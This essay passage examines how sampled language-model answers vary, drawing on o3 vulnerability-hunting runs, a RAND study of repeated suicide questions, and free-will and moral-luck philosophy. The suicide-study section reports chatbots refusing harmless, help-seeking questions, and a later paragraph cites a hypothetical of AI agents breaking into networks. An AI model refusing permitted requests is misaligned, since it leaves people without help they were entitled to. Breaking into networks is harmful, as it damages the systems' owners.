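| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines | 3 in 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3,300 lines | 0 in 100 |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 1 in 100 |

The counts of 8 and 3 are too small to establish the two- to threefold improvement that Heelan inferred from them. If both models had the same success rate of 5.5 per cent, a difference of five or more would occur roughly one time in six. Sonnet 3.5's score of zero also does not show that it lacked something Sonnet 3.7 had, since a model with a success rate of almost 3 per cent could fail 100 times in a row.

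With the shorter input, o3 falls into Wang and colleagues' transitional range. If it finds the bug in 8 per cent of runs, 36 runs give a 95 per cent chance of finding it at least once. At 1 per cent, that takes 299 runs. A security team can do that many, and Heelan compares the process to fuzzing, in which engineers feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. In reply to a comment, he argues that it doesn't matter if even 99 per cent of the results are nonsense, as long as there is a way to check them.

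Without such a check, false alarms can greatly inflate the score. In 66 of the runs on the shorter input, o3 concluded that the code had no bug, and Heelan counts another 28 reports as false positives. (With the 8 successes, these add up to 102, so perhaps a few runs produced more than one report.) So only 8 of the 36 reports of a bug were correct. If a tester had counted every such report as a success, o3's score would have been about 4.5 times as high as it should be.

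We can't calculate o3's discrimination from this, because Heelan had no version of the code without the bug. The 28 false positives are wrong claims about code that contained a bug somewhere else. He had also urged the model to report nothing rather than risk a false positive, though he says he doesn't know whether this helped. If the instruction worked, it caused some of the 66 runs in which o3 reported no bug, and those runs are weak evidence about o3's ability to find it.

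The experiment also shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a false alarm. One report from the longer input described a bug Heelan hadn't known about, in the code that logs users off. He checked it, and it was real, but a tester who scored reports only against a list of known dangers would have marked it as a false alarm. Heelan puts the ratio of useful reports to noise in this case at about 1 to 50.

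Heelan was testing o3 on several bugs he had found in ksmbd, but his post gives results for only one of them, so it doesn't show whether the model's failures cluster on particular bugs. The drop from 8 to 1 shows that the success rate on the same bug depends on how much other code surrounds it. A developer who had measured o3 only on short extracts would therefore have had the wrong success rate for whole files.

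The clearest lapse in the story is Heelan's. To fix the original bug, he proposed clearing a pointer after releasing the memory. When he read o3's report on the log-off code, he realised that this wasn't enough, because a second connection could use the memory before the program cleared the pointer. He had exploited that property in an earlier bug but hadn't thought of it this time. He went back through o3's reports on the original bug and found that some made the same mistake and others avoided it. Heelan's earlier exploit is independent evidence that he had the information he needed, whereas the only evidence that o3 could have avoided the mistake in one report is its other reports.

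### Repeated questions about suicide

Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues repeated a whole set of questions in a study published in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. They wrote 30 questions related to suicide, and 13 clinicians rated how likely an answer was to help someone harm themselves, as a member of the team explained in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, the researchers put each question 100 times to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in October 2024, which makes 9,000 responses. (Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) gives 1,000 repetitions, but only 100 fits that total.)

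The researchers classified each response as direct or indirect. An indirect response isn't quite a warning, but in the most dangerous cases the chatbots declined and encouraged the user to seek help, so we can treat it as the alarm. For the OpenAI model, which the researchers call ChatGPT, 404 Media quotes enough figures to compare the alarm rates:

| Clinicians' rating of the questions | Direct responses | Indirect responses |
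|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 100% | 0% |
| Low risk | 73% | 27% |
| High risk | 78% | 22% |
| Very high risk | 0% | 100% |

ChatGPT perfectly separated the lowest-risk questions from the highest-risk ones. It did slightly worse than chance at separating high risk from low risk, since it was more likely to hold back on the low-risk questions. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that the three chatbots together didn't meaningfully distinguish the intermediate levels, and that Gemini's odds of responding directly were 0.09 times those of ChatGPT. Those lower odds don't by themselves make Gemini safer, because they include false alarms. Psychiatric News notes that Gemini wouldn't say which state has the highest suicide rate, a question that the clinicians considered harmless.

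At the extremes of risk, ChatGPT's behaviour doesn't vary between runs. It responded indirectly to every very-high-risk question each of the 100 times it was asked. At the risk levels in between, the published percentages pool several questions. A 78 per cent rate of direct answers to high-risk questions could mean that ChatGPT answered each one directly about four times in five, or that it always answered most of them directly and never the rest.

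Some details favour the second possibility. The researchers identified particular questions about the lethality of methods that ChatGPT and Claude tended to answer directly. They also found ChatGPT averse to questions that sought help, such as a request for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, even though these were low risk. Both patterns suggest that a model's errors depend on the subject of the question. If so, most users who asked the same question would have got the same dangerous answer, and a user who got one was not just unlucky. Only the separate counts for each question could settle this.

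*Beyond Simulations* (2026) reuses the 30 questions to compare Ash, a mental health chatbot, with several GPT models. The researchers again asked each of the four models every question 100 times, and had another language model judge whether each of the 12,000 responses was direct. They also gave each model 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance use, 100 times each. After each response, they added that the request was for a presentation, to see whether a harmless-sounding excuse changed the result. This follow-up tests how responses vary within a conversation as well as between samples.

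One study compared models' answers to suicide questions by the proportion of direct responses in each risk category, using a standard significance test that treats every response as separate evidence. But if a model responds to a question the same way every time, 100 repetitions reveal no more about how it handles that risk category than one does. Ten such questions asked 100 times each would count as 1,000 observations in the test, but they would provide about as much evidence about other questions as ten responses. Grouping the results by category also hides whether the failures are concentrated in particular questions.

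The best evidence on whether errors repeat comes from *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025), in which three models rated how appropriate 48 possible replies to a suicidal person were. ChatGPT-4o rated 40 of the replies as more appropriate than expert suicidologists did, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 39 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 36. The correlation between a model's ratings on repeated runs was 0.98 for ChatGPT-4o, 0.99 for Claude and 0.73 for Gemini.

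In classical test theory, such a correlation estimates the share of variance due to stable differences between items. Chance differences between runs therefore account for only 1 or 2 per cent of the variance for ChatGPT-4o and Claude. When either model rated a poor reply too highly, it would almost certainly have done so again, so the error was part of a stable gap in its judgment. For Gemini, about 27 per cent of the variance came from the run, so it may have made some misjudgments that it would usually have avoided.

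## When only chance separates the warning from the omission

The 100 phenelzine answers all came from the same model, with the same prompt and temperature, so each had a 0.7 chance of including a warning. If one answer has a warning and another doesn't, only chance made them differ. It seems unfair to blame the run that produced one and not the run that produced the other.

Philosophers have long had a similar worry about people. Libertarians about free will hold that we have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism, so earlier events can't settle a free choice. Critics ask whether such a choice is more than luck.

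### The rollback argument

Peter van Inwagen presented this worry as a thought experiment in 2000. Alice is deciding whether to lie, and the state of the world and the laws of physics together leave both options open. She lies. God then returns the universe to exactly its state before her decision and lets events run again, thousands of times. She lies in some replays and tells the truth in others.

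Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, illustrates this with invented counts of 35 lies after 100 replays, 326 after 1,000 and 3,076 after 10,000. Anyone watching would expect the proportion to settle at about 30 per cent. Buchak sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, then the proportion of lies would almost certainly settle on a definite number as the replays went on.
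2. If it would, then that number was the objective probability that she would lie on the actual occasion.
3. An act that has a definite objective probability beforehand isn't free.
4. Therefore, Alice's act wasn't free.

The argument does not depend on what happens inside Alice when she decides, so it applies to any theory of undetermined choice. Van Inwagen himself concluded that free will remains a mystery.

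Alfred Mele's version, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), compares two possible worlds and uses no probabilities. Bob has promised to toss the coin at noon to start a football match. A gambler offers him $50 to wait until 12:02. Bob judges that he should keep his promise, but at noon he decides to wait, and pretends to search his pockets for the coin. In another possible world with the same laws and exactly the same past up to noon, Bob decides to toss the coin on time. Nothing about his character, reasons or efforts before noon explains the difference, so it seems to be just luck. Mele asks how Bob can then be to blame for cheating. He thinks libertarians need to solve this problem, but doesn't claim to have refuted them.

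### Control without a guarantee

Many of van Inwagen's opponents deny the third premise. Robert Kane gives the example of a man who brings his arm down on a glass table during a quarrel, meaning to break it. Random events in his nerves make it uncertain whether he will hit it hard enough. If the table breaks, he is responsible because he tried to break it and succeeded, and he can't excuse himself by pointing out that it might not have broken.

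Kane's reply works best for successes. If the model was trying to answer safely, we could credit it with its 70 warnings. But if the table survives, the man hasn't succeeded in sparing it, because he was trying to break it. To cover choices like Alice's, Kane supposes that the agent is trying to do both things at once, so she succeeds at something she was trying to do however the uncertainty is resolved. This doesn't cover oversights. In the runs where the question of interactions never arose, the model wasn't trying to leave the danger out, so Kane's account gives us no reason to hold it responsible for the omission.

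Laura Ekstrom objects that van Inwagen's argument works only if words like "chance" and "luck" change their meaning partway through. An act can have some probability beforehand without being a matter of chance in the sense that excludes control. Seth Shabo replies in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2011) that her objection seems plausible only because she attributes a stronger premise to van Inwagen than he needs.

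Chance may not add to an agent's control, even if it leaves that control intact. Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell argued in 2025 that free actions must be both undetermined and under the agent's control. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary on their paper, agrees that evolved creatures have real causal powers but denies that indeterminism gives them any more control over how they use those powers.

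Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, similarly argues that randomness in a language model's output isn't authorship. He thinks that to be responsible for an action, an agent must be able to commit itself to the action and regard it as its own, and its mental states must mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet argues that language models are like thermometers in this respect, so responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

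Keshet's argument barely depends on sampling. He says that free will requires acting for reasons and owning one's actions, not indeterminism. A model at temperature zero would therefore fail his conditions just as clearly, and a system that met them would still be an agent if it used random numbers. He also says that developers apply sampling only after training, but the reinforcement learning described earlier uses sampled answers during training. A model's success rate may therefore reflect which of its earlier samples earned a reward. The probabilities aren't just a record of other people's text, though this doesn't make the model an author.

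### Replays on a model

Buchak objects to the first premise of the rollback argument. Van Inwagen relies on the law of large numbers, which concerns independent trials that all have the same probability of success. Over many such trials, the proportion of successes very probably comes close to that probability. The law therefore applies to Alice only if her lying already has a fixed probability, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. The story is consistent with her lying the first time, telling the truth the next 9 times, lying the next 90 times, telling the truth the next 900 times, and so on. The proportion of lies would then keep swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11.

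Physics may not give every undetermined event a probability. Buchak cites Alan Hájek's argument that quantum mechanics mainly gives the probability of a result on the condition that someone makes a certain measurement, and gives no probability that the person will make it. She concludes that whether Alice's choices would settle on a ratio is an empirical question that nobody could test, even in principle. Schlosser defends the thought experiment against her in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*.

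Buchak's objection doesn't apply to a language model. The decoder assigns a probability to every possible answer before it samples one, so p, the probability of a warning, exists from the start. Samples with fresh seeds are independent, so the law of large numbers applies. If p is 0.7, the proportion of warnings will usually be within about 9 percentage points of 70 per cent after 100 runs, and within about 1 point after 10,000.

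Buchak's objection leaves room for libertarians to say that free acts have no definite probability beforehand. She adds that anyone who says this should also worry about probabilities that depend on what someone else freely does. If Alice has a definite chance of lying given that Mary acts in a certain way, then once Mary has acted, whether Alice lies is a matter of chance. The phenelzine user is in Mary's position, because once she sends her prompt, the model has a 70 per cent chance of warning her.

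The replays make the first two premises much more secure for the model than they are for Alice, but they don't support the third. An engineer who runs the prompt 10,000 times gets a better estimate of p, but she learns nothing about whether an act with that probability can be free or blameworthy. She hasn't quite run van Inwagen's experiment either, because she changes the seed, which is part of the state God would restore. We also can't infer anything about people from the results, because people may not have anything like a decoder.

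The engineer would do better to run Harding and Sharadin's test by replacing phenelzine with a safe drug. If most of the warnings disappear, the danger affects the odds, and the draw only determines which answer this user gets. Mele's two worlds can't show whether Bob's reasons affected his odds, because his reasons are the same in both. So a critic may be right that the difference between the two phenelzine answers is pure luck, but wrong to conclude that warning is pure luck.

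### Luck after the answer

Luck also affects what happens after an answer. Suppose two users get answers that omit the warning. One takes dextromethorphan and ends up in intensive care, while the other puts up with her cough. Thomas Nagel discussed this kind of luck in the essay *Moral Luck*. A lorry driver who neglected to have his brakes checked runs over a child who darts into the road. Another driver is just as negligent, but no child appears. Most people blame the first driver more, yet most also think that we should judge others only for what they control, and neither driver controlled whether a child would appear. Nagel saw no satisfactory way to reconcile the two judgements.

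Michael Zimmerman's solution is to distinguish how much someone is responsible for from how responsible he is. Two men shoot at their enemies with the same intention and the same aim, but a passing bird stops one of the bullets. The man who kills his enemy is responsible for more, namely a death, but according to Zimmerman he isn't responsible to any greater degree. By this standard, the two silent answers are equally bad, whatever the users did next.

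Comparing an answer that omits the warning with one that gives it is harder, because the draw affects what the model itself does, whereas the two gunmen did the same thing before luck intervened. If the act is the whole answer, one run warned the user and the other didn't, which gives us a reason to judge them differently. If the act is computing the probabilities for the next token, both runs did the same thing at the point where they diverged, and the draw, like the bird, is luck that came after the act.

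Zimmerman extends his argument to luck in circumstances. Someone who would freely have fired but never got the chance can be as blameworthy as someone who did fire. If we apply that reasoning to the model, the run that warned is no better than the silent run, because each would have done the opposite under a different draw. Both runs have the same 70 per cent tendency to warn, so only that tendency is left to judge. On this view, the model's culpability depends on its success rate, and a lapse adds nothing to it. Many people will think that goes too far, because the run that warned the user didn't omit anything.

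*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a post about whether a chatbot lasts through a conversation, describes someone who lists a few things he could do, gives each a weight, such as 50 per cent for eating a pizza and 10 per cent for going for a walk, and commits himself to whatever a random sampler picks. The post uses the case to argue that the person who goes for the walk is continuous with the one who made the list, but the case also suggests where the fault might lie when a warning is left to chance. If a doctor made such a list and put a weight of 30 per cent on leaving out a warning, we would blame her for making the list and agreeing to follow it, and it would be strange to withdraw the blame because the sampler happened to pick the warning. But a model doesn't agree to follow its sampler, and it is a company that attaches the sampler and sets the temperature.

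The company's position is much closer to that of Nagel's drivers. Suppose two companies release the same model with the same settings, and neither tests it on drug interactions. The first phenelzine user at one company gets a warning, and the first at the other doesn't. Chance produces this difference after both companies have acted. If Zimmerman is right, the two companies are equally blameworthy for the release, although only one is responsible for leaving a user without a warning.

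### Which thing had the capacity

So far, for convenience, we have treated "the model" as one thing that answered 100 times. Mandelkern (2024), in *Probabilities, Free Will*, discusses a lift whose cord has a 30 per cent chance of snapping under a load of 3,000 pounds. The chance that the lift is able to carry the load seems to be 70 per cent. Lifts don't try to do anything, so he suggests that we have in mind some unspecified person who tries to carry the load by putting it in the lift. We could similarly say that the user tries to get a safe answer. But it is clear which lift we mean, whereas with a language model there are several things that we might say have the capacity.

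The philosopher David Chalmers describes the main ones in his 2025 paper on what people are talking to when they talk to a chatbot (Chalmers, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*). His question isn't about blame. He attributes only "quasi-beliefs" to these systems, which means that we can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs, and he thinks that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs too. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out his candidates and his reasons:

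- The *model* is the mathematical function that the trained weights define. Chalmers rejects it because it is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts.
- A *physical instance* is a particular piece of hardware running the model. One conversation may move between servers in different states, and one server may handle many conversations at once.
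- A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. Chalmers's objection is that a company's software may switch to another model partway through.
- A *thread* is the series of instances that handle a conversation, each of which takes over the text so far from the one before. This is the candidate that Chalmers favours.

On the thread view, the 100 phenelzine samples are 100 different threads, because none of them continues another's text. So the user who got an answer without the warning was dealing with a thread that had answered one question, missed the danger, and never warned anyone.

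Some of Chalmers's critics think that even a thread is too long. Jonathan Birch argues that nothing persists through a conversation except an illusion of someone being there. He compares it to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, where detailed notes don't make the next doctor the same person as the last. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, is more sympathetic to threads, but suggests that if they exist, they exist at the level of the single token. He expects that an engineer could alternate between two companies' models at every token and still get a coherent answer. If so, an answer's coherence doesn't show that one thing produced it.

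If the capacity belongs to something that lasts for only one token, nothing that has the capacity lasts long enough to omit a warning from an answer. In the earlier example, there were four possible opening words, one of which never led to a warning. The computation that produced their probabilities was the same in every run and ended before the word was drawn, so any fault in it was equally present in the runs that produced a warning.

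Beckmann and Butlin think Birch underestimates the connections within a conversation. A model stores internal results for each token and uses them to compute results for later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. These links carry much more information than the visible text. When a company switches models during a conversation, the new model has to compute its own internal results from the text, so Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread. Their proposal doesn't change the result for the silent run, because each sample is also a separate virtual instance.

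They also propose a larger candidate. Models adopt characters, or personas, and training makes the helpful assistant the default. On the *model-persona view*, a mind is the set of mechanisms that produces behaviour whenever the model adopts a particular persona. All 100 samples would then come from one mind working in separate branches. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to the television series *Pantheon*, in which captors run parallel copies of an uploaded engineer and it seems natural to regard every copy as him. On this view, the 70 warnings and the 30 misses all belong to one record, as a golfer's putts do. The main objection is that the branches have no memory of one another or any other psychological connection. Beckmann and Butlin take the view seriously but don't claim to have established it. It also requires personas to have clear boundaries, and they have only partial evidence that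 personas do.

### What the other runs show

If the agent is a single run, we can't simply argue that it could have warned because it warned 70 times. The run in question never warned, and the 70 warnings came from other agents. Austin could practise the same putt again and point to his own results, but a hundred golfers who each putt once can't do that. If 70 of them succeed and 30 miss, the 30 may just be the worse players.

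The silent run had the same weights, prompt and settings as the others, so it can't have been less able to give the warning. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* changes Birch's example in a similar way, giving every doctor exactly the same brain state and history of experience. If 70 of 100 such doctors spotted an interaction, we would have good evidence that each of the other 30 had had about a 70 per cent chance of spotting it. We wouldn't need to regard the 100 doctors as one person to conclude this, because their results are evidence about the brain state they all share.

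This restores only part of the original inference, because it establishes only a good chance of warning. That is enough for the ability to warn under Willer's condition, but not under Mandelkern's analysis.

A run's chance of warning also depends on when the run began to exist. If it began when the model started to process the prompt, it had a 70 per cent chance of warning. But some servers process a shared prompt once and reuse the stored results for several answers, so we might say that a run begins to exist only when its text diverges from the others. In the four-word example, a run that opens with the bad word has no chance of warning after that word. On this view, the silent run could never have warned, because the bad word had already been chosen when the run began to exist.

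Most real openings don't rule out a later warning. An engineer could take the first sentence of an answer that omitted the warning, sample 100 continuations and count how many included it. If 20 did, the run still had about a 20 per cent chance of warning after that sentence. Researchers might also find evidence in the model's internal representations during the run. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's model, had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the line that ended with it. If researchers found a representation of serotonin toxicity in a run that never mentioned it, they would have some evidence about that particular run without relying on its duplicates.

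A thread's own record can even be worse evidence of what a model could have done than the records of other threads. Suppose the phenelzine user writes back to ask if there is anything else she should know, and the company's software passes her conversation to a stronger model, which warns her. On Chalmers's view, the same thread that missed the danger has now caught it. But that success is little evidence of what the weaker model could have done in its first answer. Ninety-nine other runs of the weaker model would be much better evidence, although they are different threads.

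This may be a reason not to settle identity first. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) questions Chalmers's approach of first deciding what a persisting interlocutor must be like and then looking for something that fits. A user who says that an answer sounds like Claude probably hasn't identified a technical level at which one interlocutor ends and another begins. Similarly, we can estimate p for a model without deciding how many interlocutors it contains.

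Deciding whom or what to hold to account is a different question, because a sanction needs a target. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical investigation into AI agents that broke into nearby computer networks. Some of the agents had stopped running months earlier. The paper distinguishes "thin" identification, which connects an AI's action to a human, from "thick" identification, which picks out an AI with stable goals that a penalty could influence. A run that omitted the phenelzine warning is a poor target for a penalty, since it may have ended as soon as it produced its answer. Thin identification leads to the company that deployed the model. The company was present throughout all 100 runs, so the whole record can be attributed to it, and it could have estimated p before the user asked her question.

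## Rare errors by a reliable agent

A company that estimates p can often raise it, but may never get it to 1. Suppose a better model warns the phenelzine user in 996 of 1,000 samples (these figures are invented too). This model clearly has the capacity to notice the interaction. If having that capacity makes an agent responsible, and if a model can be responsible for anything, then this model is responsible for missing the danger in the other four samples. Yet a conscientious person with the same record would probably get more sympathy than blame. Sripada (2019) argues in *The Fallibility Paradox* that cases like this count against one of the most popular families of theories of moral responsibility.

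### Responding to reasons

On these theories, an agent is responsible only if she is *reasons-responsive*, meaning that she can recognise reasons and act on them across a range of situations. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, point out that animals and small children also act intentionally, but mostly on their strongest desires. A normal adult can step back from a desire, evaluate it and act for a good reason instead.

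Brink and Nelkin insist that responsibility depends on having this capacity and not on using it properly. A weak-willed person who gives in to temptation has failed to respond to a good reason. If that failure were enough to excuse her, we couldn't hold her responsible for giving in.

Theorists therefore have to say how responsive to reasons an agent must be. Brink and Nelkin describe two extremes. A strongly responsive agent recognises and acts on every sufficient reason. This is too much to require, because anyone who does wrong has failed to do it. A weakly responsive agent recognises and acts on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. This seems too little, because that situation might be very extreme.

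In *Replies*, an answer to critics of their book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) defend different thresholds for the two halves of the capacity. They assess the mechanism that leads to an action, such as a person's ordinary deliberation. The mechanism must regularly recognise sufficient reasons, but it need react to such a reason in only one possible case. They justify the lower threshold by claiming that "reactivity is all of a piece", by which they mean that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any.

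Alfred Mele tested this with the example of Fred, whose fear of leaving his house has kept him indoors for ten years and makes him miss his daughter's wedding. Fred would have left if the house were on fire, because he fears fires even more, so he seems to pass Fischer and Ravizza's test. Mele doubted that someone so disabled by fear was responsible for staying at home. Fischer and Ravizza replied that Fred is responsible, unlike someone with an irresistible urge. But they wouldn't call him blameworthy, because in their terms responsibility only makes a person a candidate for blame.

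*Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) objects that psychopathy shows at least two separate systems at work in reactivity, so an ability to react to one kind of reason needn't carry over to another. Brink and Nelkin also reject the lower threshold for reacting. They require an agent to recognise reasons and act on them regularly, and they leave "regularly" deliberately vague. They suggest judging whether someone could have overcome a fear by how she would handle threats of a similar kind and size, which would exclude Fred's fire.

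The difference between the two theories may not matter much for missed warnings. Both require an agent to recognise reasons regularly, and a model that never considers drug interactions hasn't recognised the reason to warn. The theories could differ on a model that regularly notices the danger but almost never mentions it. A single possible case in which it gave the warning would satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's condition for reacting to reasons, but not Brink and Nelkin's.

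### Fei's four errors

Sripada's example is Fei, who does 1,000 trials of a psychological test called the Stroop task for an animal charity. On a typical trial, she sees the word "red" in green letters and has to say "green". Reading is so habitual that the written word tends to interfere with naming the color. Fei cares deeply about animals and tries equally hard every time. She gets 996 trials right and four wrong.

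That is an outstanding record. According to Sripada, people usually make errors on 5 to 10 per cent of the trials in which the word and the colour disagree. Rewards reduce the error rate, but virtually nobody gets through a long session without a mistake, and very large rewards can make performance worse. The paradox runs roughly as follows:

1. If a sufficiently reasons-responsive mechanism produces an action, and the agent meets the other conditions for responsibility, then she is responsible for that action.
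2. The same mechanism produces Fei's answer on every trial, and it is sufficiently reasons-responsive.
3. Fei meets the other conditions, such as knowing what she is doing.
4. Therefore, Fei is responsible for each of her four errors.
5. But she was powerless to prevent rare errors, so it seems wrong to hold her responsible for them.

Raising the reliability threshold for responsibility doesn't solve the problem. Fei would still be responsible if the threshold were 99 per cent. To excuse her, it would have to be above 99.6 per cent, and then someone slightly more reliable would raise the same problem. Only a threshold of perfect reliability would excuse every such person, and it would also excuse the weak-willed.

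Sripada compares the problem to Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe that any particular ticket will lose. But someone who believes this of every ticket seems committed to believing that they will all lose, which she knows is false. The problem arises from using a threshold to turn a high probability into an unqualified belief. Someone who uses a threshold for responsiveness likewise turns a reliability of 99.6 per cent into an unqualified verdict that Fei was in control, and reaches that verdict all 1,000 times.

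A common response to the lottery paradox is to deny that we can always combine reasonable beliefs into one large reasonable belief. A reasons-responsiveness theorist could similarly deny that control over each trial adds up to control over the whole series. This removes any contradiction, but it leaves Fei responsible for all four errors, which was Sripada's complaint.

Fischer and Ravizza could say of Fei, as they did of Fred, that she is responsible but not blameworthy. But reasons-responsiveness wouldn't then explain why she isn't blameworthy, so they would need a further theory.

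### Did a different mechanism fail?

Another reply is to challenge the second premise. Perhaps a good mechanism produced Fei's 996 correct answers and a different, unresponsive one produced her errors. Then she wouldn't have met the condition for responsibility when she made them.

Sripada answers with psychologists' models of the task. One type, the drift diffusion model, treats each answer as the result of a random walk between two boundaries. The person names the colour if the walk reaches one boundary and reads the word if it reaches the other. Attention pushes the walk towards naming the colour, while noise in the brain can push it either way at any moment. The walk usually ends at the correct boundary, but occasionally the noise carries it to the wrong one. The same parts work in the same way in both cases, so there is no good reason to say that a second mechanism took over.

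The 1,000 phenelzine samples are similar, because they all came from the same weights, prompt and temperature. Since the runs soon diverge, someone might count "continuing after a bad opening word" as a separate mechanism. But if we describe mechanisms that narrowly, we can find an unresponsive one behind almost any failure, including a deliberate one. Sripada notes that Fischer says very little about where one mechanism ends and another begins.

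One could also separate the mechanisms by whether their results express Fei's goals and her concern for animals. Her correct answers express both, while her errors conflict with them. Sripada thinks a theorist who says this has essentially given up reasons-responsiveness for a *valuationist* theory, on which people are responsible for what expresses their values. He also thinks assessing the agent instead of her mechanisms, as Brink and Nelkin do, makes little difference, since Fei is just as reliable as her mechanism.

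### Avoiding each error and avoiding them all

The last step of the paradox moves between two claims. One is that Fei could have avoided each error. The other is that she could have finished without any. If her error rate is a constant 0.4 per cent and the trials are independent, the probability of at least one error in 1,000 trials is:

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

She therefore has a 99.6 per cent chance of getting any given trial right, but only about a 2 per cent chance of getting them all right. By Willer's standard, on which an ability requires a good chance of success, she is able to get any given trial right but not to complete the session without a mistake. Even an error rate of 0.2 per cent would leave an 86 per cent chance of at least one mistake. She would need an error rate of about 0.07 per cent to have an even chance of a perfect session.

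So Fei has a good excuse if someone blames her for not being perfect, but it doesn't follow that she has an excuse for any particular error. Suppose a shop assistant is tempted to steal from the till every day, and each day there is a 0.4 per cent chance that she does. Over 1,000 working days, the chance that she steals at least once is also about 98 per cent. Nobody would accept that probability as an excuse for the theft.

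The length of the series also seems irrelevant to blame. If 1,000 equally careful volunteers did one trial each, about four would make an error. None of those four faced a long session in which an error was almost inevitable, but it would be strange to blame them more than Fei. If each phenelzine run is a separate agent, the runs are like the volunteers.

If Fei has an excuse and the shop assistant doesn't, the reason must lie in how each failure came about. The theft serves something the assistant wants, while Fei's error serves nothing she wants. This difference is central to Sripada's own valuationist view, on which an action expresses a person's values if something she values motivates it, even if she never consciously endorses it.

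Brink and Nelkin may be able to avoid the problem in a similar way. They write about *accountability*, the kind of responsibility that makes resentment and punishment appropriate. They say that a person is accountable for an action only if it reflects the quality of her will, which includes how much regard she has for other people's interests. If Fei's errors don't reflect the quality of her will, she isn't accountable for them under this condition, however reliable she is. Brink and Nelkin would still differ from Sripada, because they think someone can act with malice and yet not be accountable if mental illness prevents him from making competent decisions.

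### The drugged driver

Storrs-Fox reaches a similar view by a different route, in arguing against the principle of alternative possibilities. Philosophers often support the principle with cases like this one, which he adapts from Carl Ginet. Someone secretly puts a reaction-slowing drug in Krishani's coffee. A pedestrian runs in front of her car, and because of the drug she can't avoid hitting him. She doesn't seem responsible, and the principle offers a natural explanation, which is that she couldn't have done otherwise.

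Storrs-Fox then weakens the drug. Krishani is still able to avoid the pedestrian, but her ability is slightly more fallible than usual. Her brain could carry out the steps for braking in many slightly different ways, and the drug slows only a few of them. Unluckily, her brain uses one of the slow ones, and she hits him. She seems no more responsible than before, although this time she could have avoided him.

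So something other than inability must excuse Krishani in the second case. Storrs-Fox says that the drug *impelled* her to hit the pedestrian. The drug causes the collision in much the same way in both cases, so if impulsion excuses her in the second, it should also be enough to excuse her in the first. The first case then gives little reason to believe the principle, though Storrs-Fox doesn't claim to have refuted it. A defender could say that Krishani has two excuses in the first case, but would have to admit that impulsion alone was enough.

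Her excuse isn't that her ability is fallible, either. In another pair of cases, a mild seizure slightly weakens Adelle's control over her movements and causes her to hit Ed with a crowbar. Amelie has a similar seizure, and her ability to avoid hitting Ed is exactly as fallible as Adelle's, but she hits him of her own accord, not because of the seizure. Amelie is surely responsible and Adelle isn't, so agents with equally fallible abilities can deserve different verdicts.

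One might object that Krishani did become unable to stop, since the collision was unavoidable once her brain had started on a slow sequence. Storrs-Fox replies that every driver who hits someone loses the ability to stop shortly beforehand, just as Laura could no longer stop her punch, and this doesn't normally excuse anyone.

Krishani would still naturally say "I wasn't able to avoid him". Although this sounds like a claim of inability, Storrs-Fox reads it as "I didn't manage to avoid him", the same sense that "was able to" had for the lucky darts player. Not managing isn't an excuse by itself, though. If John promises to sit through an opera but walks out because he finds it unpleasant, he doesn't manage to sit through it, and we might well blame him.

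Storrs-Fox proposes that an action or omission is impelled if and only if it doesn't manifest what the agent cares about. It can manifest what she cares about only if her cares help cause it. John's dislike of the opera helps to explain why he left, but nothing Krishani cares about explains the collision. If she had vowed to kill this pedestrian and had driven at him deliberately, the collision would have manifested what she cared about, even if the drug had also made her unable to stop.

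The argument relies on Austin's view that a person can have a specific ability and still fail. White and Berofsky could say that Krishani lost the specific ability in both cases, so the principle explains both. The drug may also affect our judgment about blame more than Storrs-Fox allows. It is a foreign substance that somebody else put in her coffee, whereas Fei's errors come from the ordinary working of her own brain. His definition treats them alike, but our sympathy for the victim of a drugging isn't strong evidence about ordinary lapses.

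### What a model could care about

By Brink and Nelkin's threshold, a model that warns in 996 of 1,000 samples is clearly responsive enough to this danger. If it met every other condition for responsibility, its reliability would not excuse the four misses. On Storrs-Fox's account, whether it had an excuse would depend on whether the misses manifested something it cared about. He discusses only human beings, so applying his account to a model requires some idea of what it would mean for a model to care about something.

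Perhaps models care about nothing, as Keshet's comparison with thermometers suggests. He thinks a model's states mean nothing to the model itself. If so, none of its answers express anything it cares about, and it isn't responsible for its misses or its warnings, however often it misses.

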